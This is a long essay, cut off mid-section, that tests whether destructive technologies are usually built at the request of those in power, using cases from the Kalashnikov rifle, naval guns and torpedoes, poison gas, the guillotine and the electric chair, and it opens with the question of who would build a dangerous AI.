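# Why destructive technologies are usually built for those in power, and who would build a dangerous AI

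## What the claim says and how historical cases can test it

Governments, armies and ruling parties paid for most of the best-known weapons of the past two centuries, and for much of the machinery of execution and surveillance. From that record, people conclude that inventors and engineers usually build destructive technologies for those in power. People now apply this claim to artificial intelligence. A dangerous AI is an AI system able to cause mass harm, either because someone directs it to or because its makers cannot control it. It is not obvious why anybody would build one. If the historical claim holds, the explanation should lie with whoever wants such a system and can pay for it, rather than with the engineers.

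Some of the people building AI have said that it is dangerous. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, one of the companies that make frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and accused it and its rivals of gambling with people's lives. According to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a colleague replied in the company chat that staff had all been saying the same in private. That month NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* gave three reasons why such people keep building. Some think the benefits outweigh the risk, some think nobody can make the technology safe without building it first, and some expect a rival to build it anyway. None of these reasons is an order from a government, so the historical claim needs to be stated carefully before it is applied to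 AI. The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create a superintelligent AI. If he is right, most of the danger comes from AI that people direct towards harm.

### Three readings and four roles

The claim has at least three readings, and a single case can support one while contradicting another. On the funding reading, powerful bodies pay for destructive technologies. This is a weak claim, since a government that buys an inventor's finished gun already satisfies it. On the request reading, which is much stronger, development starts because powerful bodies ask for the technology. On the use reading, the powerful decide whether to use the technology once it exists, and against whom.

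Testing these readings requires distinguishing four roles. The originator is the person or group that first had the idea or made the discovery. The sponsor orders or pays for the work, and may be a state, a firm, an investor or a leader. The builder makes the thing work. The user decides to use it, even if someone else operates it. One person can hold several roles, and a role can pass to someone else.

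### Demand pull and technology push

Economists have long argued over a version of the request reading for peaceful technologies. They call development "demand pull" when it starts because someone wants a result and pays for it, and "technology push" when it starts because builders see that something can be done and then look for someone who wants it.

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that demand drives invention. Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982) summarizes his reasoning: the ability to invent is widespread and responds to profit, so a larger market attracts more invention. Schmookler tested this on patents for capital goods, the equipment that industries invest in. For each industry he compared the number of patents useful to it, P, with the amount it invested, I, in one version using the equation log P = a + b log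 I. He found b close to 1, so an industry that invested twice as much drew about twice as many inventions. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation between industries. Scherer repeated the test with the patents of 443 large American corporations and found a weaker link. His b was 0.69, so doubling investment went with about 60 percent more inventions, and investment accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the logarithmic version.

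Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticized a different group of studies, which had looked at individual firms and called demand the dominant influence on innovation. They objected that these studies defined "demand" so broadly that it included other influences, and concluded that both demand and supply matter. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, later studied 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found support for technology push but not for demand pull.

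The objection about definitions is a serious one for weapons, because every army would like more firepower for less money, so a historian can find a "demand" behind any gun after the fact. Schmookler allowed that the demand preceding a new technique might be only latent. In his sense, an inventor who guesses that armies will pay for a faster gun is responding to demand, even if nobody has asked for one. The request reading can be proved wrong only if it requires dated evidence of a request, such as a contract, a specification or a contest, from before the builders began. The clearest instances are what the historian William McNeill called command technology, weapons whose performance a government specifies before anyone has invented them.

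### Replaceability and the open door

If inventive ability is widespread, as Schmookler assumes, refusing to work on a weapon is unlikely to stop it. Replaceability is how easily a sponsor can find another builder when one refuses. When it is high, refusing spares the refuser from taking part but changes little else. Some AI builders reason the same way. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Elon Musk as saying "it's happening whether I do it or not", although it gives more weight to optimism and to people growing used to extreme risk.

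Replaceability is a matter of degree, and replaceable engineers don't by themselves make a technology inevitable. If one engineer can easily replace another, the sponsor's decision matters more, because the sponsor can still cancel the project. The outcome begins to look fixed only when sponsors are replaceable too, as when several rivals pursue the same technology.

The belief that technology's course is fixed is called technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum plays the larger part. The military historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls determinism a red herring. He prefers the medieval historian Lynn White's image, in which technology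 opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Roland adds that opening the door is also a choice. People eager to go through may hire others to open it, and people who know how to open doors may entice others through. These two cases are close to demand pull and technology push.

Roland's best evidence is that states with access to the same technology used it differently. Between the world wars, Britain and the United States developed strategic bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters. His account of the chariot supports him less well. He writes that when chariots reached the Near East, states either adopted them or dropped out of interstate war. Those states had a choice in that nobody forced them to adopt chariots, but the alternative was military irrelevance. Roland concedes that the system joining inventors and armies can become self-sustaining and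 take its members where they would not have chosen to go.

### The Kalashnikov rifle

The AK-47, the Soviet assault rifle, shows how widely the three readings can differ. In the popular story, Mikhail Kalashnikov, a sergeant from a peasant family, invents it in a flash of patriotic genius. C. J. Chivers (2011), in the HistoryNet article *These Hideous Weapons*, treats this story as a Communist Party parable and reconstructs a history in which most of the requests came from armies.

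That history begins in Germany. After the First World War some officers asked why infantry carried rifles that could kill at two kilometres when few soldiers could hit anything beyond a few hundred yards. By 1938 the German army's weapons office had contracted an ammunition firm, which developed a shorter, less powerful cartridge. Hugo Schmeisser designed an automatic rifle to fire it, and the first 50 prototypes arrived in 1942. Soviet experts adopted the concept. Modern Firearms' *Kalashnikov AK-47, AK assault rifle (USSR)* recounts that they assigned a design bureau to produce a similar cartridge, and that the Red Army's artillery department then started programmes for weapons to fire it. The first designer on the rifle, Aleksei Sudayev, produced a prototype that his supervisors found too heavy, and he fell severely ill before he could rework it. In late 1945 the department opened a secret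 contest.

Kalashnikov had already tried technology push. While in hospital with a war wound, he began sketching guns, and the sketches led to a submachine gun that nobody had ordered. The Red Army rejected it, according to Gulf News' *The factors that helped the AK-47 become the Model T*, but the gun helped him get assigned to a weapons design bureau.

Kalashnikov entered the contest with a team of officers, engineers and drafting staff. Their first entry showed limited promise, and for the last trials they submitted what was practically a new gun. Kalashnikov later claimed the redesign as his own, but his engineer, Aleksandr Zaitsev, said that he himself had proposed it and that Kalashnikov had resisted. Vasily Lyuty, an officer at the testing unit, claimed to have recommended 18 changes to the first prototype, and some colleagues alleged that Kalashnikov had copied a central idea from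 a rival, Aleksei Bulkin. Most of this testimony comes from people with an interest in the credit, and Chivers does not claim to resolve the dispute.

Every account of the rifle's design includes several people who could have done the work, so it hardly matters to Kalashnikov's replaceability which account is right. *The Kalashnikov Museum Virtual Tour*, an enthusiasts' guide and so a weaker source, counts eight other designers developing guns for the same cartridge. If Kalashnikov had refused, the Soviet army would very probably still have got its automatic rifle, though perhaps a less reliable one.

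The Soviet state then manufactured the rifle and spread it abroad. One plant in the Urals was producing it when Stalin died in 1953. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Union tried to win allies by giving away or selling rifles and the right to make them. China began production in 1956, and subsidised plants opened across the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe. Chivers credits this policy, more than the design, for the total number of rifles, estimated at up to 100 million. The policy also led governments to lose control over who used them. In Uganda the dictator Idi Amin hoarded the guns, but the government later lost control of his storehouses, and the weapons reached warlords, criminals and Joseph Kony's army of child soldiers.

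| Role | Who held it for the Kalashnikov rifle |
|---|---|
| Originator | German officers and Schmeisser for the concept; several claimants for the Soviet design |
| Sponsor | The Soviet state, through the Red Army's artillery department |
| Builder | Kalashnikov's team, then state factories |
| User | The Soviet state and its allies; later also insurgents, warlords and criminals |

The funding reading clearly fits, since the Soviet state paid for the contest, the trials and the factories. The request reading also fits if the story starts with the short cartridge, because each army asked for its rifle before its designers began work on it. If the story starts with rapid-fire guns, the request came after the invention, because nineteenth-century inventors developed those guns on their own initiative and then sold them to governments. The use reading fits the early years but not much of the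 later history, when people with no state behind them could get the rifle and choose their own targets.

Kalashnikov's view of his responsibility changed over time. When a reporter asked him in 2007 how he could sleep, he replied that he slept well and that politicians were to blame (The Conversation, *What is the deadliest weapon of the 20th century?*). Near the end of his life, he wrote to Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, asking whether he was guilty of the deaths his rifle had caused, even those of enemies. The Patriarch answered that responsibility lay with the ill-intentioned people who used the weapon, not with its inventor, according to Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014). In the longer English text of the letter given by the blogger dynomight in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, Kalashnikov traced his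 work to the battlefield of 1941, where three soldiers had one rifle between them. He may well have felt that, but a builder's motive does not settle who first asked for the weapon.

The letter is uncertain evidence of remorse. WGBH's *Letter Kalashnikov suffered remorse over rifle he invented* (2014) dates it to May 2012 and reports that his daughter believes a priest helped him with it. Millennium Post's *Kalashnikov was not unaffected by deaths from rifle* (2014) dates it to about six months before his death in December 2013 and says nobody could independently confirm its authenticity. Kalashnikov was born in November 1919 and gave his age in the letter as ninety-three, which favours the later date.

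### What famous cases leave out

The Kalashnikov rifle is one well-documented case, which cannot establish what is usual, and adding more famous cases helps less than it might seem. The essay by dynomight sets Kalashnikov beside the inventors and scientists behind the Gatling gun, rockets, the aeroplane, dynamite and the atomic bomb. Every one of these inventions ended up in war, so the series includes no inventor whose work stayed peaceful and no weapon that every army turned down. According to AcaWiki's summary, Mowery and Rosenberg's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* criticises demand-pull studies for the same fault, among others, because they selected their cases by the outcome they were trying to explain. Someone who examines only successful products will find a willing buyer for each, because a product without one would not be in the sample.

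Failed and refused projects leave few records, which biases the historical evidence. Kalashnikov's rejected submachine gun is known today mainly because he later became famous. Other unsolicited designs must have been forgotten along with their inventors, which makes technology push look rarer than it was. Propaganda can make it look more common, as it did in the Soviet Union by crediting a lone inventor with work the state had ordered. The surviving cases also probably overstate how replaceable builders are, because a refusal is more likely to be remembered if the sponsor found a substitute and the weapon was built than if the refusal ended the project.

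Another weakness of the funding reading is that any expensive technology needs a rich sponsor, as railways and oil refineries did. If "powerful" simply means "able to pay", the reading is true of every costly project and isn't specific to destructive ones. A claim specific to destruction would need evidence that powerful bodies pay for a larger share of destructive technologies than of equally expensive harmless ones, and a list of famous weapons includes no harmless technologies for comparison. Cheap destructive technologies are a better test because their builders could have managed without a sponsor.

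## From inventors' offers to government specifications, 1800–1918

For much of the nineteenth century, inventors thought of weapons first and then tried to sell them to governments, which often refused. The idea that weapons are built because governments request them therefore fits this period badly. A list of famous weapons leaves out such refusals.

### Offers that governments turned down

In 1797 Robert Fulton, an American engineer later famous for his steamboats, offered the French government a submarine. France was at war with Britain, and Fulton proposed to blow up British warships for a payment per ship. The navy minister refused, partly because he considered this way of fighting dishonourable and would not give Fulton's crew commissions for it. Napoleon's government later let Fulton build and test the boat, the *Nautilus*, but he never managed to sink a British ship with it, and the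 French lost interest.

In 1804 Fulton took his mines to Britain, the country he had designed them to defeat. The prime minister, William Pitt, gave him a contract, and in October 1805 Fulton blew up a brig in a demonstration off the Kent coast. Less than a week later the Royal Navy beat the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, and the British government lost its main reason for wanting mines. Earl St Vincent, who had recently run the Admiralty (the department in charge of the navy), thought Pitt a fool for encouraging them. Britain already commanded the sea, so it had nothing to gain from a cheap weapon that might let a weaker navy take that command away.

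St Vincent was right that a government already winning has good reason to leave a new weapon undeveloped, which counts against a simple version of the claim that destructive technologies are usually built for those in power. France stood to gain from a new weapon and still gave up on Fulton, which suggests that an inventor needed both a weapon that worked and a ruler who would benefit from it.

In 1812 Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer, gave the Prince Regent a secret plan to drive defenders out of fortified ports with sulphur fumes. A committee of senior officers declined to use it, apparently in part because an enemy who learned the secret could use it against Britain. Another committee rejected the fumes in 1846 as contrary to the principles of civilised warfare. Cochrane tried again during the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia, but a further committee refused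 him in 1854. The next year the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, was willing to let him try the plan on the besieged port of Sevastopol, but the city fell first.

The refusals held for more than forty years, even though the plan was cheap and its inventor persistent. But they were less firm than that suggests, because the committees kept the plan secret rather than destroying it, and a long siege was enough to change a prime minister's mind.

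### The hope that deadlier weapons would reduce war

Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked rapid-fire gun in 1862, during the American Civil War, without an order from any army. The Union's chief of ordnance, James Ripley, was wary of new types of weapon and showed little interest. General Benjamin Butler bought a dozen for his own command, but the US Army did not adopt the gun until 1866, after the war.

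Gatling later said he had wanted his gun to save lives. He argued that if one man with a machine could do the battle duty of a hundred, armies could be much smaller, and fewer soldiers would face battle and disease. dynomight dates this explanation to 1861, the year of the invention, but it comes from a letter Gatling wrote in 1877, after more than a decade of selling the gun, so it is weak evidence of his original motive.

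The reasoning is also faulty. A gun that lets one man do the work of a hundred lets a general shrink his army only if he wants to do no more fighting than before. If his enemy has the same gun, he will want both the gun and the men. By 1914 the European powers had machine guns and armies of millions.

Alfred Nobel, the Swedish chemist who invented dynamite in 1867, sold most of it to miners and builders, and he did not get rich by selling weapons. When Bertha Kinsky, later the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, raised dynamite's military uses with him in 1876, he replied that it was too weak. He wanted to produce something so destructive that war would become impossible. His argument relied on frightening governments out of fighting, much as later theories of nuclear deterrence did, and not on making armies smaller.

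Nobel decided that explosives could not bring peace because they affected too small an area. According to dynomight, he told a friend that war had to become as deadly for civilians at home as for troops at the front, and he suggested using bacteriology. He also came to think that peace required an international agreement to act against any aggressor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weapons alone could bring it.

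Meanwhile he had started working on munitions himself. In 1887 he patented ballistite, a smokeless propellant for guns. France turned it down because it already had a powder of its own, and Italy bought it. In Britain, two chemists on a government explosives committee, to whom Nobel had described his work, patented a similar powder called cordite. Nobel's company sued and lost. (The dynomight essay credits Nobel as a co-inventor of cordite, which is more than the courts gave him.)

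Gatling and Nobel both assumed that governments would acquire the weapons. Whether deadlier arms then led to less war depended on what those governments did, and neither inventor had a say in that.

### Armstrong's gun

The Crimean War brought the British state and its inventors closer together. For forty years after Napoleon's defeat, the army and navy had felt little need for new guns. *Battleships and Dividends* (Marchisio, 2012) describes how they widened the barrels of old cannon to take larger shot, which saved the cost of casting new ones. Then, at the battle of Inkerman in November 1854, two 18-pounder guns saved the British from a rout, but 150 men needed three hours to drag them into position. Inventors sent the War Office, which ran the army, hundreds of proposals for better artillery. It offered grants for the most promising, and the government funded 23 inventors.

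William Armstrong, a Newcastle solicitor turned engineer who made hydraulic cranes, thought it a scandal that military engineers were decades behind civil ones. His friend James Rendel, also an engineer, persuaded him to try designing a gun. By the following month, according to *Armstrongs and Vickers Become Armament Firms*, Armstrong had taken a design in person to the Duke of Newcastle, the war minister, who ordered up to six guns.

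An official committee reported on the first of them, a small 3-pounder, in November 1855 and recommended larger trials. Victorian Forts' *Armstrong* records that an enlarged version performed well in accuracy and range, and that Armstrong submitted an 18-pounder in 1858. The gun's main features, loading from the rear and a grooved barrel that spun the projectile, were old ideas that better metalworking had made practical in artillery. The government gave Armstrong £7,219 towards the work.

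Armstrong's gun falls somewhere between demand pull and technology push. The War Office wanted better guns but had not specified what they should do, and Armstrong designed his before he received an order. But the state started paying before anyone knew whether the gun would work, so it shared the risk of development, which no government had done for Gatling.

Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester engineer who became Armstrong's rival, had more trouble getting money at first. He wanted to measure the most accurate rifles available and find out by experiment why they shot so well. The American Society of Arms Collectors' *Joseph Whitworth and His Guns* (1991) recounts that he offered his time free if the government paid the direct costs, including an enclosed shooting gallery. A committee thought this excessive, at a time when Britain planned to make a million muskets, for which its usual contractors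 would have charged at least £2 million. The government later relented and paid for the gallery, but never adopted Whitworth's rifle for general use.

Armstrong did much better for a while. He received a knighthood and a government post, and the company that made his guns at Elswick, near Newcastle, received a government contract. Newcastle University's *Lord Armstrong* notes that the government later ended the contract. This left him in 1863 with a fully equipped gun factory and no customers at home, so he sold abroad. According to *Arms and the State*, his first foreign buyers included both sides in the American Civil War, and China, Chile and Japan followed in the 1870s and 1880s.

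The British state had thus helped to create a major gun maker and then, fairly deliberately, given up most of its control over who used the guns. Marchisio finds only one British law before 1914 that specifically dealt with arms exports, an act of 1900, and no sign that any government used it. Ministers expected naval wars to be short and to be decided by the fleets that existed on the first day. If so, foreign orders could do little harm, and they kept British factories ready for an emergency at the buyers' expense.

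### How the navy began to ask for inventions

William McNeill placed the rise of command technology in the 1880s. In *The Pursuit of Power*, he argues that from the eleventh century onwards military activity responded increasingly to markets as well as to rulers' commands, and that only in modern times has command been replacing the market again. Command technology is an early part of that return to command.

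McNeill thought that European guns had improved only marginally between the 1470s and the 1840s, and at that pace government arsenals could make most of what armies and navies needed. From the late 1850s, new guns and warships became outdated within a few years. Private firms could now sell governments weapons that the arsenals did not make, but they had to build each new weapon at their own risk before the Admiralty would decide whether it wanted one.

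In the 1880s naval officers began to specify the performance they wanted and invite firms to meet it, rather than wait for inventors' offers. A firm then knew what to aim for and who would probably pay, so it could justify spending more on development. If it succeeded, rival navies had to respond, which soon gave the officers reason to ask for something better.

The quick-firing gun is an example of this process. By the 1880s small, fast torpedo boats could threaten a battleship, and its guns were too slow to stop them. Navy General Board makes this point about the first British battleships to carry 6-inch guns, completed in 1883. The Admiralty had already advertised in 1881 for a gun that could fire at least twelve shots a minute. Naval Gazing's *The QF Gun* (2018) counts the Hotchkiss company's 6-pounder of 1884 as the first quick-firing gun. Its shell and powder came in a single cartridge,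 so the crew no longer had to load them separately. Armstrong's company and others then made larger versions, which for a time rivalled the main guns of battleships in importance.

The Admiralty's dated specification came before the gun, which is the evidence needed to show that the gun was built on request. But the specification was itself a response to other people's inventions. The officers already knew that rapid fire was possible, because Helge Palmcrantz had designed the multi-barrelled Nordenfelt machine gun in 1873. They needed a larger rapid-firing gun because of the torpedo, which a private engineer had developed.

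The officials who wrote the specifications and the manufacturers who fulfilled them also knew each other well. *The Business of Armaments* describes the Admiralty seeking out talent at Armstrong's company and exchanging staff with it. An official with friends at the works could easily ask for something he knew its engineers could nearly do. In the records, that would look like demand pull, even though the firm's abilities had shaped the request.

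McNeill's thesis also fits the navy much better than the army. According to figures Marchisio cites, between 1909 and 1914 the British army still placed 80 percent of its orders for guns and shells with state factories, while the navy placed 80 percent of its orders with private firms.

### The naval scare of 1884

The other half of the thesis is about money. In 1884 Lord Northbrook, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that he would not know how to spend a larger budget (Cesario 2016). That September the journalist W. T. Stead published a series of newspaper articles claiming that the navy could no longer protect Britain against France and Russia combined. His sources included officers who thought the budget too small, among them Captain John Fisher, who later ran the navy.

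The Conservative opposition took up the cause, and businessmen lobbied for more spending in the hope of orders. Armstrong told his shareholders that the worries were "well founded". William Gladstone's government gave way and provided an extra £3.1 million for two battleships, seven cruisers and a large number of torpedo boats. It ordered both battleships and five of the cruisers from private yards, because the state dockyards could not build so many ships at short notice. One of the battleships went to Armstrong's yard. *The Pursuit of Power* lists idle shipyards' search for contracts among the causes of the new alliance between the navy and industry.

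Further scares in 1888 and 1893 led to naval programmes of £21.5 million and £31 million. In 1889 the government announced that the navy should be at least as strong as any two others combined, so any foreign building programme became an argument for British orders. Firms came to count on the work. In 1888 Vickers and two other steel companies complained to a parliamentary committee that they were still waiting for orders they had expected since 1884. By 1907 Armstrong and Vickers were the second and third largest private employers in Britain, excluding the railways, and cuts to the naval budget would have put a great many people out of work.

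Marchisio took the spending figures from the official naval estimates. Contracts with private firms for ships, engines and other hardware rose from £842,000 in 1879–80 to £5.2 million in 1897–98, or from 8 to 23 percent of the naval budget. He puts the 1897–98 share at 35 percent because he includes guns. Including them exaggerates the growth, because before 1888 the War Office supplied the navy's guns, mostly from the state factory at Woolwich, and their cost did not appear in the navy's purchases.

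Arms firms were probably not the only source of demand for their products. O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, thinks it unfair to blame one group for manipulating the public, because no interest group was united or strong enough to do so. He still attributes much of the size of the new fleets to the scares, which gave naval officers and their allies leverage over ministers who wanted to economise. Marchisio also points to causes that had little to do with lobbying, including faster obsolescence, costlier ships and the growth of foreign navies.

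These disputes also make it harder to say who "those in power" were. In 1894 Gladstone, in his fourth term as prime minister, had to resign because he opposed the latest naval programme. The admirals and their supporters got the ships they wanted by pressuring the rest of the government to pay for them.

### Torpedoes and who owned them

Katherine Epstein's history of the torpedo is a good test of how far governments directed the development of weapons. The modern torpedo, which has its own engine, began as an idea that nobody had commissioned. *The invention of the military-industrial complex* (2014), an extract from her history published in Salon, describes how in 1864 Giovanni de Luppis, a retired Austrian naval officer, took his plans to Robert Whitehead, a British engineer who built engines for the Austrian navy. The design did not work, so Whitehead started again. By 1866 he had a prototype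 that travelled about 200 yards at 6 knots.

The Austrian navy was Whitehead's patron but could not afford exclusive rights. Whitehead and Fisher, then a commander, lobbied the British Admiralty to try the torpedo, and Britain signed a contract in 1871. Before the First World War, Whitehead's factory at Fiume, on the Adriatic, sold torpedoes to 23 countries. A German competitor most likely stole his plans in 1873 and was soon selling a near copy. The US Navy tried to avoid buying from Whitehead by developing a torpedo invented by one of its officers, J. A. Howell. It began testing Howell's design in 1870 but started buying Whitehead's in 1891.

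So far this is technology push, with inventors selling finished goods to whoever would pay. That stopped working as torpedoes became more complicated. By the early twentieth century, the guidance systems of an American torpedo had about 500 parts, while the army's standard rifle had ninety in total. Such a weapon took years of expensive development, which was too risky for a firm to fund alone when it might have only one customer at home. *Torpedo* describes how the British and American navies responded by investing in private firms' research, instead of buying finished weapons or developing them from scratch at public expense.

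Epstein keeps McNeill's term "command technology" but qualifies it. In her account, such technology is so sophisticated and expensive that neither the state nor private firms can develop it alone. The government replaces the market, but it can't just give orders because it needs the firms to cooperate. The navies also didn't always know what to ask for. Officers disagreed about how torpedoes would change tactics, and the specifications kept changing. A specification is therefore better evidence that a government wanted something than that it led the work.

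It also became hard to say who had invented what, because people often invented, developed and produced a torpedo at the same time and in the same workshop. Someone with a good idea and no money had an interest in calling the idea the invention and everything after it "mere" development, while someone who had turned another person's idea into a working weapon had an interest in arguing the opposite. The distinction between originator and builder is useful to historians, but the people arguing about it then had money at stake.

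The arguments went to court, and the governments won. They applied eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, to inventions. They also used laws against spying, written for other purposes, to stop firms from selling abroad. Contractors protested that losing the world market damaged their property rights, but judges tended to overlook those rights when national security seemed to be at stake.

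Epstein's later book, *Analog Superpowers*, covers a similar dispute. Early in the twentieth century, the British inventors Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood worked out how to aim a battleship's guns in poor conditions, using the most advanced analogue computer of its day. The book's subtitle calls what happened to such technology theft (Hoover Institution, 2024). A government that lets an inventor take the early risks and then seizes the result has not requested the weapon in any ordinary sense, but it still ends up controlling it.

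Governments also took steps to make builders replaceable. According to Salon, they could subsidise a new competitor, build their own factory, as the US Navy did at Newport and the Royal Navy at Greenock, or let firms export so that suppliers in different countries competed with each other. All three had drawbacks, and exporting gave away secrets. Firms tried to protect themselves by forming cartels. How easily a sponsor could replace a builder therefore depended both on how many people had the necessary talent and on what the sponsor had already spent.

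### What happened when governments asked everyone

The best numbers on ideas from outsiders come from the First World War. In 1915 the US Navy set up the Naval Consulting Board under Thomas Edison and invited suggestions from the public. The figures usually quoted are that the board received about 110,000 submissions, about 110 got past the examiners, and one reached production. That one is usually identified as the Ruggles orientator, which was a machine for training pilots rather than a weapon. Britain's Munitions Inventions Department, also founded in 1915, received tens of thousands of proposals and found a use for only a small fraction.

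These numbers are weaker evidence against technology push than they seem, because most submissions came from amateurs, who had little idea what the armed forces already had or had already tried. Armstrong had gone straight to a minister and Whitehead to the navies, and an established engineer with a promising weapon could still do that in 1915. We can therefore learn very little from the counts about the people most likely to have a useful idea.

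They also reflect both the quality of the ideas and the willingness of the armed forces to listen. Edison, a professional inventor though hardly an impartial judge, complained that he had made about 45 inventions during the war and that the navy had shelved all of them. Time was also short, because the United States was at war for only nineteen months, less time than Armstrong needed to get from his first order to his 18-pounder.

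Some unsolicited ideas succeeded by another route. Wilfred Stokes, who ran a British engineering company that made cranes, designed a simple trench mortar early in 1915 without an order. The War Office rejected it at first. It went into production after the politician David Lloyd George took an interest, and the British army used it widely for the rest of the war. A count of letters to an inventions board would miss a case like this, so we cannot use the boards' figures to work out how many successful weapons began as unsolicited ideas. The figures do show that asking the whole public for ideas is a very inefficient way to get a successful weapon.

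### Fritz Haber and chlorine

The German army's use of poison gas in 1915 began with a general request for help from chemists. By the end of 1914 the war in the west had settled into trenches, and Germany was short of shells. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, wanted a way to break the stalemate, and his officers asked chemists for ideas. Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin, proposed chlorine and pressed the army to use it.

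Haber had to press quite hard for the use of gas, because several commanders found it dishonourable or expected the enemy to reply in kind. Duke Albrecht of Württemberg, whose army faced the Belgian town of Ypres, agreed to try it. Haber helped to recruit and train the special troops and went to the front to supervise them. On 22 April 1915 the gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The high command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap, for which Haber later blamed the generals.

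Haber originated and built the chlorine weapon, and the army sponsored and used it. Without him, Germany might have used chlorine later or differently, but he could not have used it without the generals' consent. British committees had refused Cochrane such consent for decades. The German commanders had similar objections, but they faced a stalemate, as Palmerston's government had at Sevastopol. That siege ended before Cochrane could try his plan, while the German stalemate lasted long enough for Haber to try his.

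Refusals by scientists made no visible difference. The physicist Max Born refused to work on poison gas. The chemist Otto Hahn objected that gas would violate the Hague Convention, an international treaty on the conduct of war, but joined after Haber told him it would save countless lives by ending the war sooner. Haber's institute switched to military research, well before the state weapons laboratories of the 1930s and 1940s. The British army released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and the war continued for another three years.

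## Execution machines, death camps and surveillance systems

A gun maker whose own government turned him down could try a foreign one, as Armstrong and Whitehead did. The inventor of an execution machine had less choice, because only the state may execute criminals, and it usually has to change the law before it can adopt a new method. Laws, official reports and contracts tend to survive, so it is often easier to find out who asked for an execution machine than who asked for a weapon.

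### The guillotine

Before the Revolution, French executioners beheaded nobles and usually hanged commoners. Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, a professor of anatomy and a deputy in the National Assembly, proposed that everyone condemned to death be executed the same way. Macmillan's *The Guillotine* notes that Guillotin also suggested building a beheading device. The Assembly dealt with equality first, voting on 3 June 1791 that everyone condemned to death should be beheaded. It put the rule into the new penal code that September.

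The Assembly had now ordered beheadings without a reliable way to carry them out. In a memorandum quoted in guillotine.dk's *Why was it necessary to use a machine for beheading?*, Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, warned that swords often broke. He also warned that if several people were to be executed on the same occasion, the blood would terrify those still waiting and the execution would turn into a struggle. He asked for some means of holding the condemned person still. On 17 March 1792 Antoine Louis, the secretary of the Academy of Surgery, submitted a report proposing a machine. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, he could consult drawings of similar devices that executioners in England, Scotland and Italy had used occasionally since the twelfth century.

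guillotine.dk's *The History of the Guillotine* dates the next steps. On 5 April a carpenter named Guidon, who built the city's scaffolds, asked for 5,660 livres. He blamed the price partly on the difficulty of finding workmen willing to do such a job. Five days later Pierre-Louis Roederer, a senior official in the Paris administration, agreed a price of 960 livres with Tobias Schmidt, a German harpsichord maker. On 17 April, as Executed Today recounts, Louis, Sanson and several other doctors watched the machine behead three corpses, and Sanson used it on a robber later that month.

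The guillotine is a very clear example of a technology built on request, because a dated law came before the design. The builder was also easy to replace. Schmidt, who built it, had no experience with execution equipment and charged about a sixth of Guidon's price, although Guidon's estimate included the scaffold and Schmidt's may not have. Similar machines had existed for centuries, so engineering problems had not kept France from using one.

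The people who asked for the guillotine wanted executions to be equal and quick. Within two years the revolutionary government was using it to kill thousands of people. Guillotin and Louis had no control over that, just as Gatling had no control over the size of armies.

### The electric chair

New York's legislature made a more open request than the Assembly had. The Buffalo dentist Alfred Southwick had suggested electrocuting condemned prisoners instead of hanging them. According to Invention & Technology's *Inventing Electrocution*, the legislature considered the suggestion for a year and in 1886 created a commission to find the "most humane and approved method" of execution. Southwick was one of its three members, and the lawyer Elbridge Gerry was its chairman. The commission compared methods ranging from the garrotte to the firing squad and recommended electrocution, and the governor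 signed a law adopting it in June 1888.

The man with the idea helped write the answer to the legislature's question, and the legislature might not have asked it without him, so this may be demand pull only on paper. Historians of naval guns face the same problem with Armstrong's friends at the Admiralty.

The choice of current brought in commercial interests. Thomas Edison's company supplied direct current, and George Westinghouse's supplied alternating current, which was winning customers. If New York executed people with Westinghouse's current, the public might decide it was too dangerous for homes. American Heritage describes Edison inviting reporters to his laboratory to watch him kill animals, from cats to horses, with 1,000 volts of alternating current. ABA Journal's *Aug. 6, 1890* claims that Edison used proxies to promote electrocution in New York, and that by the time the law passed,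 his allies controlled the chair's technical development.

One of those allies was Harold Brown, an electrician who had campaigned against alternating current. Miskell's *Executions in Auburn Prison, Auburn, New York* reports that Austin Lathrop, the superintendent of state prisons, hired him to install the equipment at three prisons. Westinghouse refused to sell Brown any generators, but Moran's *The execution of William Kemmler* recounts that he got three through a second-hand dealer in Boston, with Edison's secret help. Kemmler, whom a Buffalo jury had convicted of murder, challenged the sentence as far as the US Supreme Court and lost. He died in the chair on 6 August 1890, after a first attempt failed to kill him.

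Edison saw the state's search for a humane method of execution as an opportunity to damage Westinghouse, his competitor in the market for electric light. That market was far larger than the one for execution equipment, and he did not stand to make much from selling to prisons. His plan failed, and within a year alternating current had half the lighting market, but New York kept the electric chair. Westinghouse's refusal to supply its machines failed too, because the manufacturer of a general-purpose product can't easily control who buys it second-hand.

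### Topf und Söhne

J. A. Topf und Söhne was a family company in Erfurt that made brewing equipment. In 1914 it began building cremation ovens for German towns, and it became the market leader, though ovens were always a small part of its business. When the Second World War began, the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, approached the company with orders for ovens. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons* records that the first were portable ovens for Buchenwald, where disease had killed large numbers of prisoners. Kurt Prüfer, the company's oven engineer, designed a version that burned more than one body at a time, which German cremation law prohibited.

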